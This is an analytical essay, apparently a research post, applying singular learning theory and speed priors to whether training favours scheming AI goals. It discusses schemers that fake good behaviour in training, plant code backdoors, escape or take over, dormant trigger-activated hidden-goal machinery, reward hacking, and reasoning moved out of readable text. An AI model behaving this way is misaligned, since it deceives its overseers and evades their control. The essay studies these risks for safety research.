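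Reading one stored bit three times lowers λ from 1/2, the value for an unprotected bit, to 1/4. Storing three copies raises λ to 3/4, because each copy contributes 1/4. With five readings of one bit λ falls to 1/6, and with five stored copies it rises to 5/6.

Duplicating the parameter in (a + b)x doesn't raise the learning coefficient, because an error in b can cancel an opposite error in a. With error-corrected copies, error probabilities can't be negative, so a mistake in one stored copy can't offset a mistake in another.

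The difference also shows up at a finite tolerance. If each error probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of settings with a loss below one millionth is 0.1% for a single reading, 1.8% for three readings of one bit, and about 0.007% for three stored copies.

These values of λ assume squared error. If the correct output is certain and the model gives a wrong output with probability p, the usual log loss is about p, not p². All three values of λ would then double, to 1, 1/2 and 3/2, but their ranking would stay the same. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, avoid the doubling by mixing a small amount μ of random noise into both the true outputs and the model's predictions, which makes the excess log loss near a solution proportional to the squared error. This holds only when p is well below μ, so if μ is one billionth, a learner needs far more than a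 billion samples before the smaller values of λ apply.

### The cost of the vote

Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of the bound. Choose a set of d possible misreadings and rule out all the others. If the program still gives the correct output whenever at most C of these misreadings occur in a run, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

This gives exactly 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4 for the three cases above. The restriction to a chosen set of misreadings is necessary because no later step can correct an error in writing the final output. The machine can also misread the instructions that carry out the vote, since they too must be on the tape. Murfet and Troiani therefore do not claim that voting lowers λ when every part of the program is subject to error.

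Error correction can still lower λ for a long program. Suppose a program has 100 binary symbols, each of which can ruin the output if misread, so λ = 50. Running the program three times and voting on the answers reduces this to 25, but takes longer. If the vote needs 20 more unprotected symbols, they add 10, for a total of 35. A vote of this size lowers λ only if it protects more than 40 symbols. With a million samples, the reduction of 15 in λ lowers the free energy by about 207 nats, ignoring constants. Under the Solomonoff prior, the 20 extra bits instead make the program about a million times less probable.

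Parts of a program that are never used also add to its complexity in this model, though by a reduced amount. Murfet and Troiani examine a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. They run it for two steps on six short strings and consider 30 ways to misread its instructions. For 24 of these, a single misreading doesn't change any output, often because the machine never reaches the instruction. Their bound for these 24 is 6, half of what it would be without this robustness. It isn't zero, because misreadings can combine. For example, one misreading can make the machine write a B instead of an A, which brings it to an instruction it normally never uses, and misreading that instruction then gives the wrong answer.

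All of these values depend on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani point out that one could build a machine that recognises a particular piece of code and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors inside that piece would then have no effect. They know of no counterpart to the invariance theorem that would limit how much the values differ between machines.

### From Turing machines to networks

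A network has no direct equivalent of reading a symbol again. If training leaves a weight 0.01 too high, the error is the same every time the network uses the weight, so using it three times doesn't give three independent samples. Later layers could achieve the same reduction in λ by removing the error's first-order effect on the output. For example, if the output changes only in proportion to the square of the error, the excess loss grows as the fourth power of the error and the weight contributes 1/4 to λ. Any remaining first-order effect, however small, brings the contribution back to 1/2, as with Vaintrob's small mismatches.

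The lemma concerns errors in the program. The inputs in the model are always exact, so the lemma gives no reason to expect robustness to unusual inputs. One commenter on *Simple versus Short* nevertheless took its lesson to be that training selects programs robust to errors in their inputs, and had used this idea to think about whether training would select schemers.

The essay also suggests that in reinforcement learning, a policy that takes effective control of its environment might correct its own errors as it goes, which could allow a simpler policy with lower free energy. This would connect λ to goal-directed behaviour, but the essay includes no calculation.

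### Backup attention heads

*Simple versus Short* acknowledges that nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction, and suggests backup heads as a possible example. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. When researchers ablate a head (remove its contribution), other heads, called backup heads, sometimes make up for much of what was removed.

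The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

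*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair across model sizes and families, but it never perfectly restored a head's role. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so directly rewards backups. Dropout therefore can't explain the self-repair in those models, which leaves room for an explanation based on λ.

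The compensating heads fit this explanation less well. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 example to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name. When the three main heads are removed, these two attend less to the name and so suppress it less. This restores part of the answer without any spare copy of the removed heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they gradually changed a component's signal from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting the component. The contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Of those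 68 units, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the main component in the intact model and opposed it less as its signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed roughly in a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair has little effect on λ. Suppose a counterweight cancels 90% of any small error in a component's output. The excess loss falls by 99% but is still quadratic, so λ is unchanged. The weight causing the error can move ten times as far for the same loss, which lowers the free energy by 2.3 nats at every n. Training might still favour counterweights for this reason, but the benefit would be in the constant term. The evidence covers only one kind of judgement and one well-known circuit, and the linear relationship held only within the signal's normal range.

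Ablation also changes the weights much more than the small perturbations that determine λ. A head that compensates when three others are removed may have no effect on the loss when the weights of those three change only slightly. Showing that training favors error correction because error correction lowers λ would require comparing solutions with and without it that fit the data equally well, and none of these experiments does that.

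### Machinery for a hidden goal

Suppose a network contains machinery that is inactive on the whole training distribution but would pursue a different goal if some unusual input activated it. Like the ReLU unit above, it adds nothing to λ. Training may still be biased against it, because the free energy also has a constant term, and most settings of the inactive weights don't form working machinery.

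Suppose the machinery consists of 100 weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, and works only if each is within 0.1 of a particular value. Each weight has a one in ten chance of being in range, so the share of settings that work is 10^(−100). The weights are silent whether or not the machinery works, so all settings fit the data equally well. Working machinery therefore has a free energy about 230 nats higher than useless weights in its place. If 10^40 different arrangements worked, the difference would still be about 138 nats. More training data doesn't change these odds, because the silent weights don't affect how well the model fits it.

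So λ doesn't rule out unused machinery, but it doesn't explain why any would appear. A low λ at a solution with unused machinery reflects how many weights are free, most of which would do nothing useful if activated. Murfet and Troiani expect that terms of constant order may matter for learning programs. With enough data, a lower λ in the parts that do run could still outweigh the 230 nats. If λ were lower by 20, this would happen once n exceeded about 100,000.

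Gradient descent is another obstacle. Weights that don't affect the training loss receive no gradient from it, so training can't build the machinery while it is inactive. The machinery would have to be left over from a time when it was active, or develop as a side effect of something useful. Weight decay would then gradually shrink its weights.

In a network with smooth (analytic) units, a part that contributes nothing throughout some range of continuous inputs contributes nothing for any input. A part that acts on other inputs can therefore be only nearly silent in training. If it changes the outputs by about one part in a million, the excess loss is around 10^(−12), and its weights would start to add to λ log n only at around a trillion samples. The restriction doesn't apply in the same way to ReLU units, which can be exactly silent, or to language models, which have discrete inputs.

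Silent machinery would be hard to find by examining the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it. They instead remove the main components first and look for parts that then become more important. This separated the known backups in GPT-2 small from other heads far better than measurements on the intact model did. The LLC doesn't reveal whether silent machinery works either, since it has the same value at weights where the machinery works and at weights where it is broken.

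A program-length prior gives a similar result. If the machinery takes 332 bits of code, a program that includes it has 2^(−332) of the prior weight of the same program without it, which is also about 10^(−100), whatever the amount of data. As in the padding argument, arbitrary dead code barely reduces the total weight when all its possible versions are counted, and only code that has to be specific reduces it substantially.

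Program length and volume give different measures of complexity when the machinery is regular or repeated. If all 100 weights must have the same value, a program can state the value once and add an instruction to copy it, which may take only a few dozen bits. A uniform prior over the weights still gives 10^(−100). A program that already has a planning routine can call it again for a second goal, but a network may need a second working copy if the first is in the wrong layer, and all of that copy's weights must be right too. A routine therefore adds its full length to a program only once, while each separate copy in a network reduces the volume, through λ if the copy is active in training and through the constant if it is not.

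Most of what a schemer needs would not be silent, because the extra reasoning that Pope pointed to happens on training inputs. Small errors in the weights that do this reasoning could change the outputs and raise the training loss, in which case those weights would add to λ. The calculation for silent machinery applies better to a network that behaves well in training without this reasoning and switches to another goal on a particular trigger.

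## Whether the measure charges for running time

A schemer's extra reasoning takes time as well as weights. Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the Solomonoff prior counts running time, so both treat a program that runs for a century the same as one of equal length that finishes in a second. Some AI safety researchers hope that a penalty on computation would count against schemers, so it matters whether λ includes such a penalty.

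### Levin complexity and the speed prior

Levin complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x. Doubling the running time adds as much complexity as making the program one bit longer.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a prior on this idea in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He postulated that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His speed prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gets half the weight. Within a phase, each program also has a weight of 2^(−length).

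Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that the speed prior gives a program with running time t a weight of about 2^(−2 × length)/t, so the program's length counts twice. They proposed a variant with weight 2^(−length)/t, which follows Levin complexity directly.

Suppose two programs produce the same data. One is 100 bits long and takes 2^40 (about a trillion) steps. The other is 110 bits long and takes 2^10 (1,024) steps.

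| Prior | Cost of the short, slow program | Cost of the long, fast program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the short program |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 140 bits | 120 bits | about a million to 1 for the fast program |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 240 bits | 230 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the fast program |

With 120 bits instead of 110, the fast program would still win under the variant but lose under Schmidhuber's prior.

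The penalty can grow with the amount of data. If one program takes n steps to print the first n symbols and another takes n², the odds shift towards the faster one by a factor of n, the same shift that a difference of 1 in λ would produce. But if both programs take a fixed number of steps per symbol, the ratio of their running times stays the same as n grows, and so do the odds.

### Speed arguments about scheming

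Hubinger set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He defines simplicity by what the weights have to specify, and speed by how much computation the model does when it runs. He thinks simplicity favours a deceptive model, because it can work out what its developers want from its knowledge of the world and doesn't need the intended goal written into its own. But speed counts against it, because it needs at least a couple of extra steps of reasoning, for example that it wants gold coins in the long term and should therefore do well in training for now.

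Hubinger doubts that speed will help much. The size of a network normally determines how long it can run, so he calls speed "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". He also expects a strong bias towards speed to make models worse. His evidence is double descent, in which test error falls as models grow, then rises, then falls again. In the translation models he discusses, the error peaks at about the smallest size that fits the training data perfectly.

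That is weak evidence about speed, because the smallest model that fits the data also has the fewest weights, so the curve is just as much evidence against parameter counts. Carlsmith also reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data perfectly anyway. A mild penalty on running time need not harm prediction. Filan and colleagues proved that if a deterministic sequence can be computed in polynomial time, a predictor based on their variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors.

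Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer does. It has to decide to do well in training, and it has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for example by putting backdoors into code, and then it has to avoid getting caught. He estimates the computation needed only for the first. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and the decision takes ten of them. The schemer then uses about 0.1% of its computation on the decision, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

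Carlsmith calls this calculation hazy. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion that it should do well in training. Storing it would take up space, as a more complex goal does, and SGD might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The result of checking for opportunities is harder to store, because it can change. He also points out that training may have too much slack to respond to differences this small. Both effects could disappear in the noise from choices such as when to stop training.

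Levin complexity gives the argument almost no support. Ten extra steps in 10,000 add log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, while Carlsmith estimates that the schemer's simpler goal gives it an advantage of up to 50 bits. To cancel 50 bits, the schemer would have to run 2^50 times as long. A penalty of five bits per step would cancel them in ten steps, but that is far harsher than the penalty in either speed prior. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the claim that a "sharp" speed prior could eliminate the reasoning that deception requires. It replies that with enough variety in the tasks and a large enough model, speed and simplicity both favour models that learn while they run, which can bring back the bias towards simplicity.

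### Running time in a fixed network

For a given input, a network of fixed depth performs the same operations whatever its weights are. Multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. All solutions therefore have the same running time, and λ, which depends on how the loss changes with the weights, has no term for it. The noisy Turing machine in *Simple versus Short* also runs for a fixed number of steps, so a program that could finish early has no advantage.

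A longer computation can have a lower λ. In the earlier example of a 100-symbol program, voting over three runs lowered the free energy by about 207 nats. Levin complexity would add only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for the extra time.

A model that uses one weight k times shows how the effect can go in either direction. Its output is wᵏx, where w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

- If the correct output is 0, the excess loss is w^(2k), up to a constant factor, so λ = 1/(2k). Each extra step shrinks the error further, and λ falls as the computation gets longer.
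- If the correct output is x, the excess loss near w = 1 is about k²(w − 1)². λ is 1/2 for every k, but the range of good weights is k times narrower because errors accumulate. This adds log k nats to the free energy, which is log₂ k bits.

The second result equals what Levin complexity adds for k steps. But it appears in the constant term, not in λ, and it comes from accumulated errors rather than from running time itself. If the model had two such weights and both had to be right, the addition would be twice as large.

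Steps that need their own weights can add much more to the free energy. If each of a schemer's ten steps needs 20 extra weights, and the loss rises quadratically in all 200, λ rises by 100, which adds about 1,380 nats to the free energy at a million samples. This increase comes from the extra weights, so it would be the same if the ten steps ran in parallel.

The size of this penalty depends on whether scheming needs new circuits. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning may need extra parameters as well as extra time. Hubinger instead supposes that a deceptive model uses planning abilities it already has. But if the circuits for those abilities are in the wrong layer, the network needs a second copy of them, so a limit on running time can increase the number of weights needed.

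### What a fixed depth rules out

The architecture also sets a hard limit on computation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a similar approach for programs, which fixes a time limit in advance and then looks for the shortest program that finishes within it. A program that uses the full time counts as no more complex than an equally long one that finishes at once, whereas Levin complexity adds a penalty for running time.

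For networks, theorists often describe the limit with the complexity class TC⁰. It contains the functions that circuits of some fixed depth can compute with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the length of the input. Each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and Goldberg and colleagues describe these circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, as complexity theorists generally assume, such a transformer can't evaluate nested expressions of every depth.

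Nobody has proved that assumption. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls it a central open problem to show that some explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in such circuits. The limit also depends on width. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that if the width can grow with the input, a transformer can collect the whole input at one position and do the rest of the computation in a wide layer there, which removes the advantage of depth.

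A result about infinitely wide transformers comes closer to showing a bias against slow computations. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) study these transformers, which can express essentially any function. They train a transformer on problems up to a certain size and ask whether it can learn to solve problems of a larger size T from a few more examples, whose number grows only with the logarithm of T. They prove that it can do so only if some algorithm solves most instances in a time that grows roughly as T³, because the trained transformer's predictions can be computed in about that time. If finite networks approach the infinite limit quickly enough, the bound improves to about T².

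One version of the theorem covers Bayesian learning with a normal prior over weights, so such a prior can disfavour slow algorithms without any explicit penalty on time. But the theorem doesn't explain all of the experimental results. The transformers learned sorting and string matching but failed to find shortest paths or minimum cuts, even with 40 layers, although the bounds allow both tasks. The bounds also concern how running time grows with problem size, so they can't separate two goals when one just needs ten more steps on every input.

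### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token (a word or part of a word) requires another pass through the same weights, so the total running time depends on how much the model writes. Two solutions that give the same answers can therefore take different amounts of time.

Written reasoning also loosens the limit on depth. With suitable hand-set weights, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. But *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* cites a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues that the functions such a transformer can learn from short inputs and extend to longer ones still lie in TC⁰. The theorem assumes a particular model of learning, and it doesn't restrict what a transformer can do with inputs of the lengths it trained on.

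For a schemer, the main change is that it can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back, and reuse the same planning machinery, whichever layer that machinery is in. Extra steps then need fewer extra weights, so they are likely to add less to λ than they would in a single pass.

Whether training penalises running time depends on how developers set the reward. If they reward only the final answer, extra text doesn't reduce the reward until it reaches the length limit, and training will favour longer reasoning where it improves the answers. If they penalise length, a goal that requires more written reasoning fits the training objective less well. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to 0.00001 nats per token, and a schemer writes 20 more tokens per answer. Over a million samples this adds 200 nats, as much as a difference of about 14.5 in λ. The comparison is only illustrative, because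 Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover a log loss with a length penalty added. But a length penalty can push training directly towards shorter reasoning, whereas a lower λ creates no gradient between solutions with equal loss.

Hubinger suggests that pressure for short written reasoning could act as a bias towards speed on each input, rather than a cap on the longest computation. Deception would add unnecessary work on easy inputs, but it might still be the easiest approach on inputs that require long, complex reasoning. He therefore expects a model that is deceptive on only some inputs. He doesn't claim that such a bias would generalise well.

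A length penalty also applies only to the text, so it doesn't affect a model that carries out the ten extra steps within a single forward pass. The penalty could therefore move a schemer's reasoning out of the text, where people might have read it, and into the model's layers.

### Adding time through the loss

Replacing Levin complexity with λ removes a penalty on running time, but in Carlsmith's example that penalty is only 0.0014 bits. Program length never included such a penalty, so replacing it with λ doesn't remove one. The architecture still limits the total computation, and λ still reflects any extra weights the reasoning needs, but neither provides the gradual penalty on time that the speed arguments rely on. Anyone who wants that penalty has to add it separately.

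One can often add a penalty for running time through the loss. If the extra reasoning lowers a schemer's reward, the two goals don't fit the training data equally well, so premise 1 of the argument from simplicity fails. Even a tiny difference in fit could matter. If the simpler goal has an advantage of fifty bits, or about 35 nats, an extra loss of 0.000035 nats per sample over a million samples would cancel it. Whether losing 0.1% of its computation would raise a model's loss that much depends on how much spare capacity it has.

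## Comparing goals and concepts as regions of weight space

Premise 4 of the argument from simplicity ranks two goals. One can rank them by program length by writing a program for each and comparing the lengths. Ranking them by λ requires first specifying which weights have goal A and which have goal B, because λ describes how volume shrinks within a region of weight space.

### Two goals that always agree in training

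In a well-known experiment, an agent learned to play game levels that always had a coin at the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recounts this case and studies a similar one in language models, where the reward for a multiple-choice answer is correct but correlates with the answer's position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers such cases by defining a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. This definition is a precise version of premise 1.

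A model with two weights is enough to show what λ does here. Its output is

a·x₁ + b·x₂

where x₁ might stand for the coin and x₂ for the end of the level. The correct output is x₁, but x₁ = x₂ throughout training. The weights (1, 0) pursue x₁ and the weights (0, 1) pursue x₂. Only the sum a + b affects the training loss, so the excess loss is (a + b − 1)², up to a constant factor. Both goals lie on the line a + b = 1, where the loss is equally low everywhere, and λ is 1/2 at every point of it.

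In this model, the LLC can't determine which of the two goals the posterior favours, although *Patterning* describes it as the quantity that decides between algorithms with equal loss. Both goals have the same LLC and a multiplicity of 1, and more data of the same kind leaves them tied. The constant term doesn't separate them either. A uniform prior gives equal volume to equal stretches of the line, and a normal prior centred on zero favours an even mixture of the goals but gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal density.

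Gradient descent does select one point on the line. Each step changes a and b by the same amount, so a run that starts from zero ends at (1/2, 1/2). If the network receives x₁ at twice the strength, the run ends with 80% of the output coming from x₁ and 20% from x₂, but λ is still 1/2 everywhere on the line.

### Which weights have a goal

One proposal is to judge by behaviour on all inputs, including those that never occur in training. Brown and Young (2026) measured goals this way in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, so that "red" and "cross" corresponded to x₁ and x₂. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes each.

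The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each of 108 agents, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, although training did not require consistent choices between objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, much as the stronger input matters more in the two-weight model.

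A definition by behaviour still needs a tolerance, because only the point (1, 0) pursues x₁ exactly, and a point has no volume. One could include all weights within 0.1 of it, but both the tolerance and the choice of test inputs affect which networks count as having the goal. Networks with the same behaviour can also have different LLCs. The region's λ is the lowest of these, which may belong to a network that training never reaches.

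Another proposal is to define the regions by internal mechanism. This could separate a schemer from an honest model even if both behaved alike on every tested input. The difficulty, as Furman points out in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, is that a smooth path of weights can connect two mechanisms with no natural boundary between them.

The weights (1 − t, t) form such a path between the two goals, and the training loss stays constant as t goes from 0 to 1. The boundary one would draw between the goals depends on the test input. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output changes sign at t = 1/2, but for an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, it changes sign at t = 1/4.

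The third proposal is to take a trained network that seems to have the goal and use a small neighbourhood of its weights. Researchers do this when they estimate an LLC, and it requires no definition of a goal. For the same reason, the result describes only that network, and another network with the same goal may have a different LLC. The neighbourhood can also include other goals. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0) contains equally good weights that take 7% of their output from x₂. The method also can't assess a goal that training has never produced, because it needs a trained network.

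Hoogland told Filan that changing the data used to evaluate a network's LLC can reveal more about the network. In one experiment, attention heads that had looked alike could be told apart when his group measured them on code. A similar measurement might reveal which of two goals a network has. But if networks with the two goals give different outputs on the new data, at least one of them is no longer at a minimum of the loss, and λ is undefined there.

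### Counting the constraints that data impose

The tie between x₁ and x₂ follows from a general rule. If the best weights near some point form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction off it, then λ is half the number of those directions, the count that Chen and colleagues used for their pentagon and hexagon. Each direction corresponds to one independent constraint that the data impose on the weights. The two-weight model has only one constraint, a + b = 1.

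The length of a goal's description makes no difference to λ. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs that are always equal in training, with one weight for each. The goal "pursue x₇" takes about 10 bits to state. A goal that mixes all 1,000 inputs in arbitrary proportions, specified to ten digits each, takes about 33,000 bits. Both satisfy the single constraint that the weights add up to 1, so both have λ = 1/2. The Solomonoff prior would make the first goal about 2^33,000 times as probable as the second, while a uniform prior over the weights gives the same probability to equally large neighbourhoods of the two solutions.

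*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) works out a case with six weights, arranged in two matrices whose product must equal a given non-zero column of two numbers. The data impose two constraints, so λ = 1 at every solution. This is true whether the two numbers are 3 and 5 or have thousands of random digits.

The condition that the loss rises quadratically is essential. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a formula for some cases where it fails. Suppose r of a model's d weights change its predictions to first order, independently of one another, and the others have no effect until order k. If no other weights nearby are equally good, and the effects of the two groups don't cancel, then

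λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/k)

Each weight in the first group counts fully, and each weight in the second counts as 1/k. The simple count can also be wrong when the set of functions is smooth. For example, the functions that Graziani's one-neuron network can compute form a straight line, but λ still drops at the zero function.

If two goals fit the data equally well, their learning coefficients λ can differ only if the data constrain a different number of directions in weight space for each goal, or if the loss around one of them rises more slowly than a quadratic.

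### Closing a gate or removing the parts

Different numbers of constraints can arise even when two solutions compute the same function. Suppose a model has three weights, x, y and z. The weights y and z are two parts of some unwanted machinery, and x is a gate that multiplies the output of both. The correct output is zero, so the excess loss is

D = (xy)² + (xz)²

There are two ways to reach zero loss. Closing the gate requires only x = 0, so λ = 1/2. With the gate open, removing both parts requires y = 0 and z = 0, so λ = 1. At a million samples, the difference of 1/2 favors the closed gate by a factor of n^(1/2), or 1,000.

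The constants change this ratio only slightly. If each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, then among settings with excess loss below one millionth, those whose parts are clearly present (√(y² + z²) above 0.5) are about 1,240 times as common as those whose gate is clearly open (|x| above 0.5). With ten parts behind the gate instead of two, settings that remove them all would have λ = 5, and the factor from λ would be 10^27.

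A programmer would probably call the version without the parts simpler, because it leaves out code that does nothing. But λ is lower when the gate stays closed and the parts can take any values. As with other silent machinery, most of those values would not necessarily do anything useful if the gate opened.

Gradient descent also favors closing the gate here, but much less strongly. With very small steps, it leaves x² − y² − z² unchanged, so it closes the gate if x² starts out smaller than y² + z² and removes the parts if x² starts out larger. When starting points are drawn uniformly, 74% of runs close the gate. These odds of about 2.8 to 1 don't depend on the amount of data.

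The three proposals differ on whether this model's two solutions count as the same. Both solutions output zero on every input, so a definition by behaviour treats them as one. A definition by mechanism separates them, although they are joined by a path of zero loss, along which the parts shrink to zero from (0, 1, 1) and then the gate opens. An LLC measured in a small neighbourhood also separates them, since it changes from 1/2 to 1 as soon as the gate opens.

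Furman hopes that degeneracy can supply the missing boundaries between programs. In this model it does so between the two sets of solutions, which meet where all three weights are zero. Kurumadani warns that formulas for smooth points don't apply there; the rule for products gives λ = 1/2. But the line between pursuing x₁ and pursuing x₂ has no such point, so degeneracy gives no boundary between those goals.

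### How data and degeneracy choose

Networks with equal training loss can use different mechanisms, which generalise differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) base an argument about alignment on this fact in their position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. Most alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences, work by changing the training data. The data shape the loss landscape, including its degeneracy, and the landscape influences which mechanism develops. The paper concludes that developers need to understand each step from data to generalisation, because testing alone can't reveal how a network will generalise.

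In the two-weight model, data can determine which goal training selects by giving the two goals different losses. Suppose x₂ is zero in one training example out of 10,000, while the correct output is still x₁, and each such example adds one nat to the loss of a network that pursues x₂. A million samples contain about 100 of these examples, which gives x₁ an advantage of about 100 nats. This advantage comes from the loss, so premise 1 no longer holds.

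The posterior can favour a more degenerate solution over one with lower loss. In their position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. The aligned solution has the lower loss, so the training data specify it. But if it also has the higher λ, the free energy formula implies that the posterior favours the misaligned solution until there is enough data. They add that pruning and quantisation, used to fit models onto small devices, might push further towards the simpler solution because both give up some performance for lower complexity.

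The doubtful step is the assumption that aligned behaviour has the higher λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support it by noting that human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, whereas a shortcut could satisfy most of the training data with fewer effective parameters. A lower λ is plausible for a shortcut that gets the hard cases wrong. It is less clear for a goal that handles every training case correctly, as premise 1 requires, because such a goal must also produce the right outputs in the edge cases.

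### Goals in reinforcement learning

Goals usually come up in discussions of reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and receives rewards. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this setting, because the agent's behaviour affects which data it sees and a reward is not the probability of a correct answer.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem by replacing the loss with the regret G(w), which is how much less reward the policy with weights w earns on average than the best policy. A sample is now a trajectory, the record of one episode. The probability of weights w is proportional to the prior times exp(−nG_n(w)), where G_n estimates the regret from n trajectories. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced some of these trajectories, so each one counts in proportion to how likely the policy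 with weights w is to produce it, relative to the policy that did. To leading order, the free energy formula keeps the same form, with regret in place of loss, and λ is the exponent for the volume of weights with low regret.

The theorem assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. The assumption fails in a game of chance, where a lucky run can earn more than the best policy's average. At a local minimum that isn't global, the theorem also needs a condition like relatively finite variance.

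Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised learning in that rewards have no natural unit, whereas the supervised loss does. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes regret count ten times as much against λ without changing the task. How much performance counts relative to simplicity is therefore partly a matter of choice, although two goals with equal regret remain equal in regret at any reward scale.

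Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In the runs they analysed most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The policy typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

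The average estimated LLC over 25 runs was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each transition. This matches the prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The ranking of the phases looks solid, but the sizes of the estimates are less certain. With the sampler settings used, a direction adds almost its full amount to the estimate only if its curvature is well above 0.2. Late in the third phase, the LLC also drifted down while the policy hardly changed, so behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

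By these numbers, "go to the corner" seems simpler than "go to the cheese", but it also had higher regret in these runs. Elliott and colleagues connect the result to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Premise 1 describes a different case, where the cheese is always in the corner, so both goals earn the same reward. A mouse trained this way does learn to go to the corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. It is unknown whether a lower λ causes this, because the reported LLCs come from a regret function that penalises going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

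Brown and Young trained some agents on two goals in sequence, and goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. When the two goal objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Because a Bayesian learner that updates on all the data from both stages ends with the same posterior in either order, λ can't explain this effect.

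### Concepts and their substitutes

The same questions arise for concepts. Developers may want a model to judge answers by their quality, but length, for example, might predict the training ratings just as well. Elliott and colleagues mention length as a pattern reward models are known to learn, and suggest that the free energy formula would favour it if it fits the ratings about as well as quality does.

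A small extension of the two-weight model shows when this would happen. Let the output be a·s + b·h, where s is a substitute that the network can read off directly and h is the human-like concept, which it has to compute using k further weights v. With the right weights v*, h equals s on every training input. The excess loss then behaves like

(a + b − 1)² + b²·‖v − v*‖²

A network that uses only the concept has a = 0 and b = 1. The data constrain all k weights as well as the sum a + b, so λ = (k + 1)/2. A network that uses only the substitute needs a = 1 and b = 0, and its k other weights can take any values, so λ = 1. With k = 10, λ is 5.5 for the concept and 1 for the substitute. At a million samples, this difference favours the substitute by a factor of 10^27, ignoring constants.

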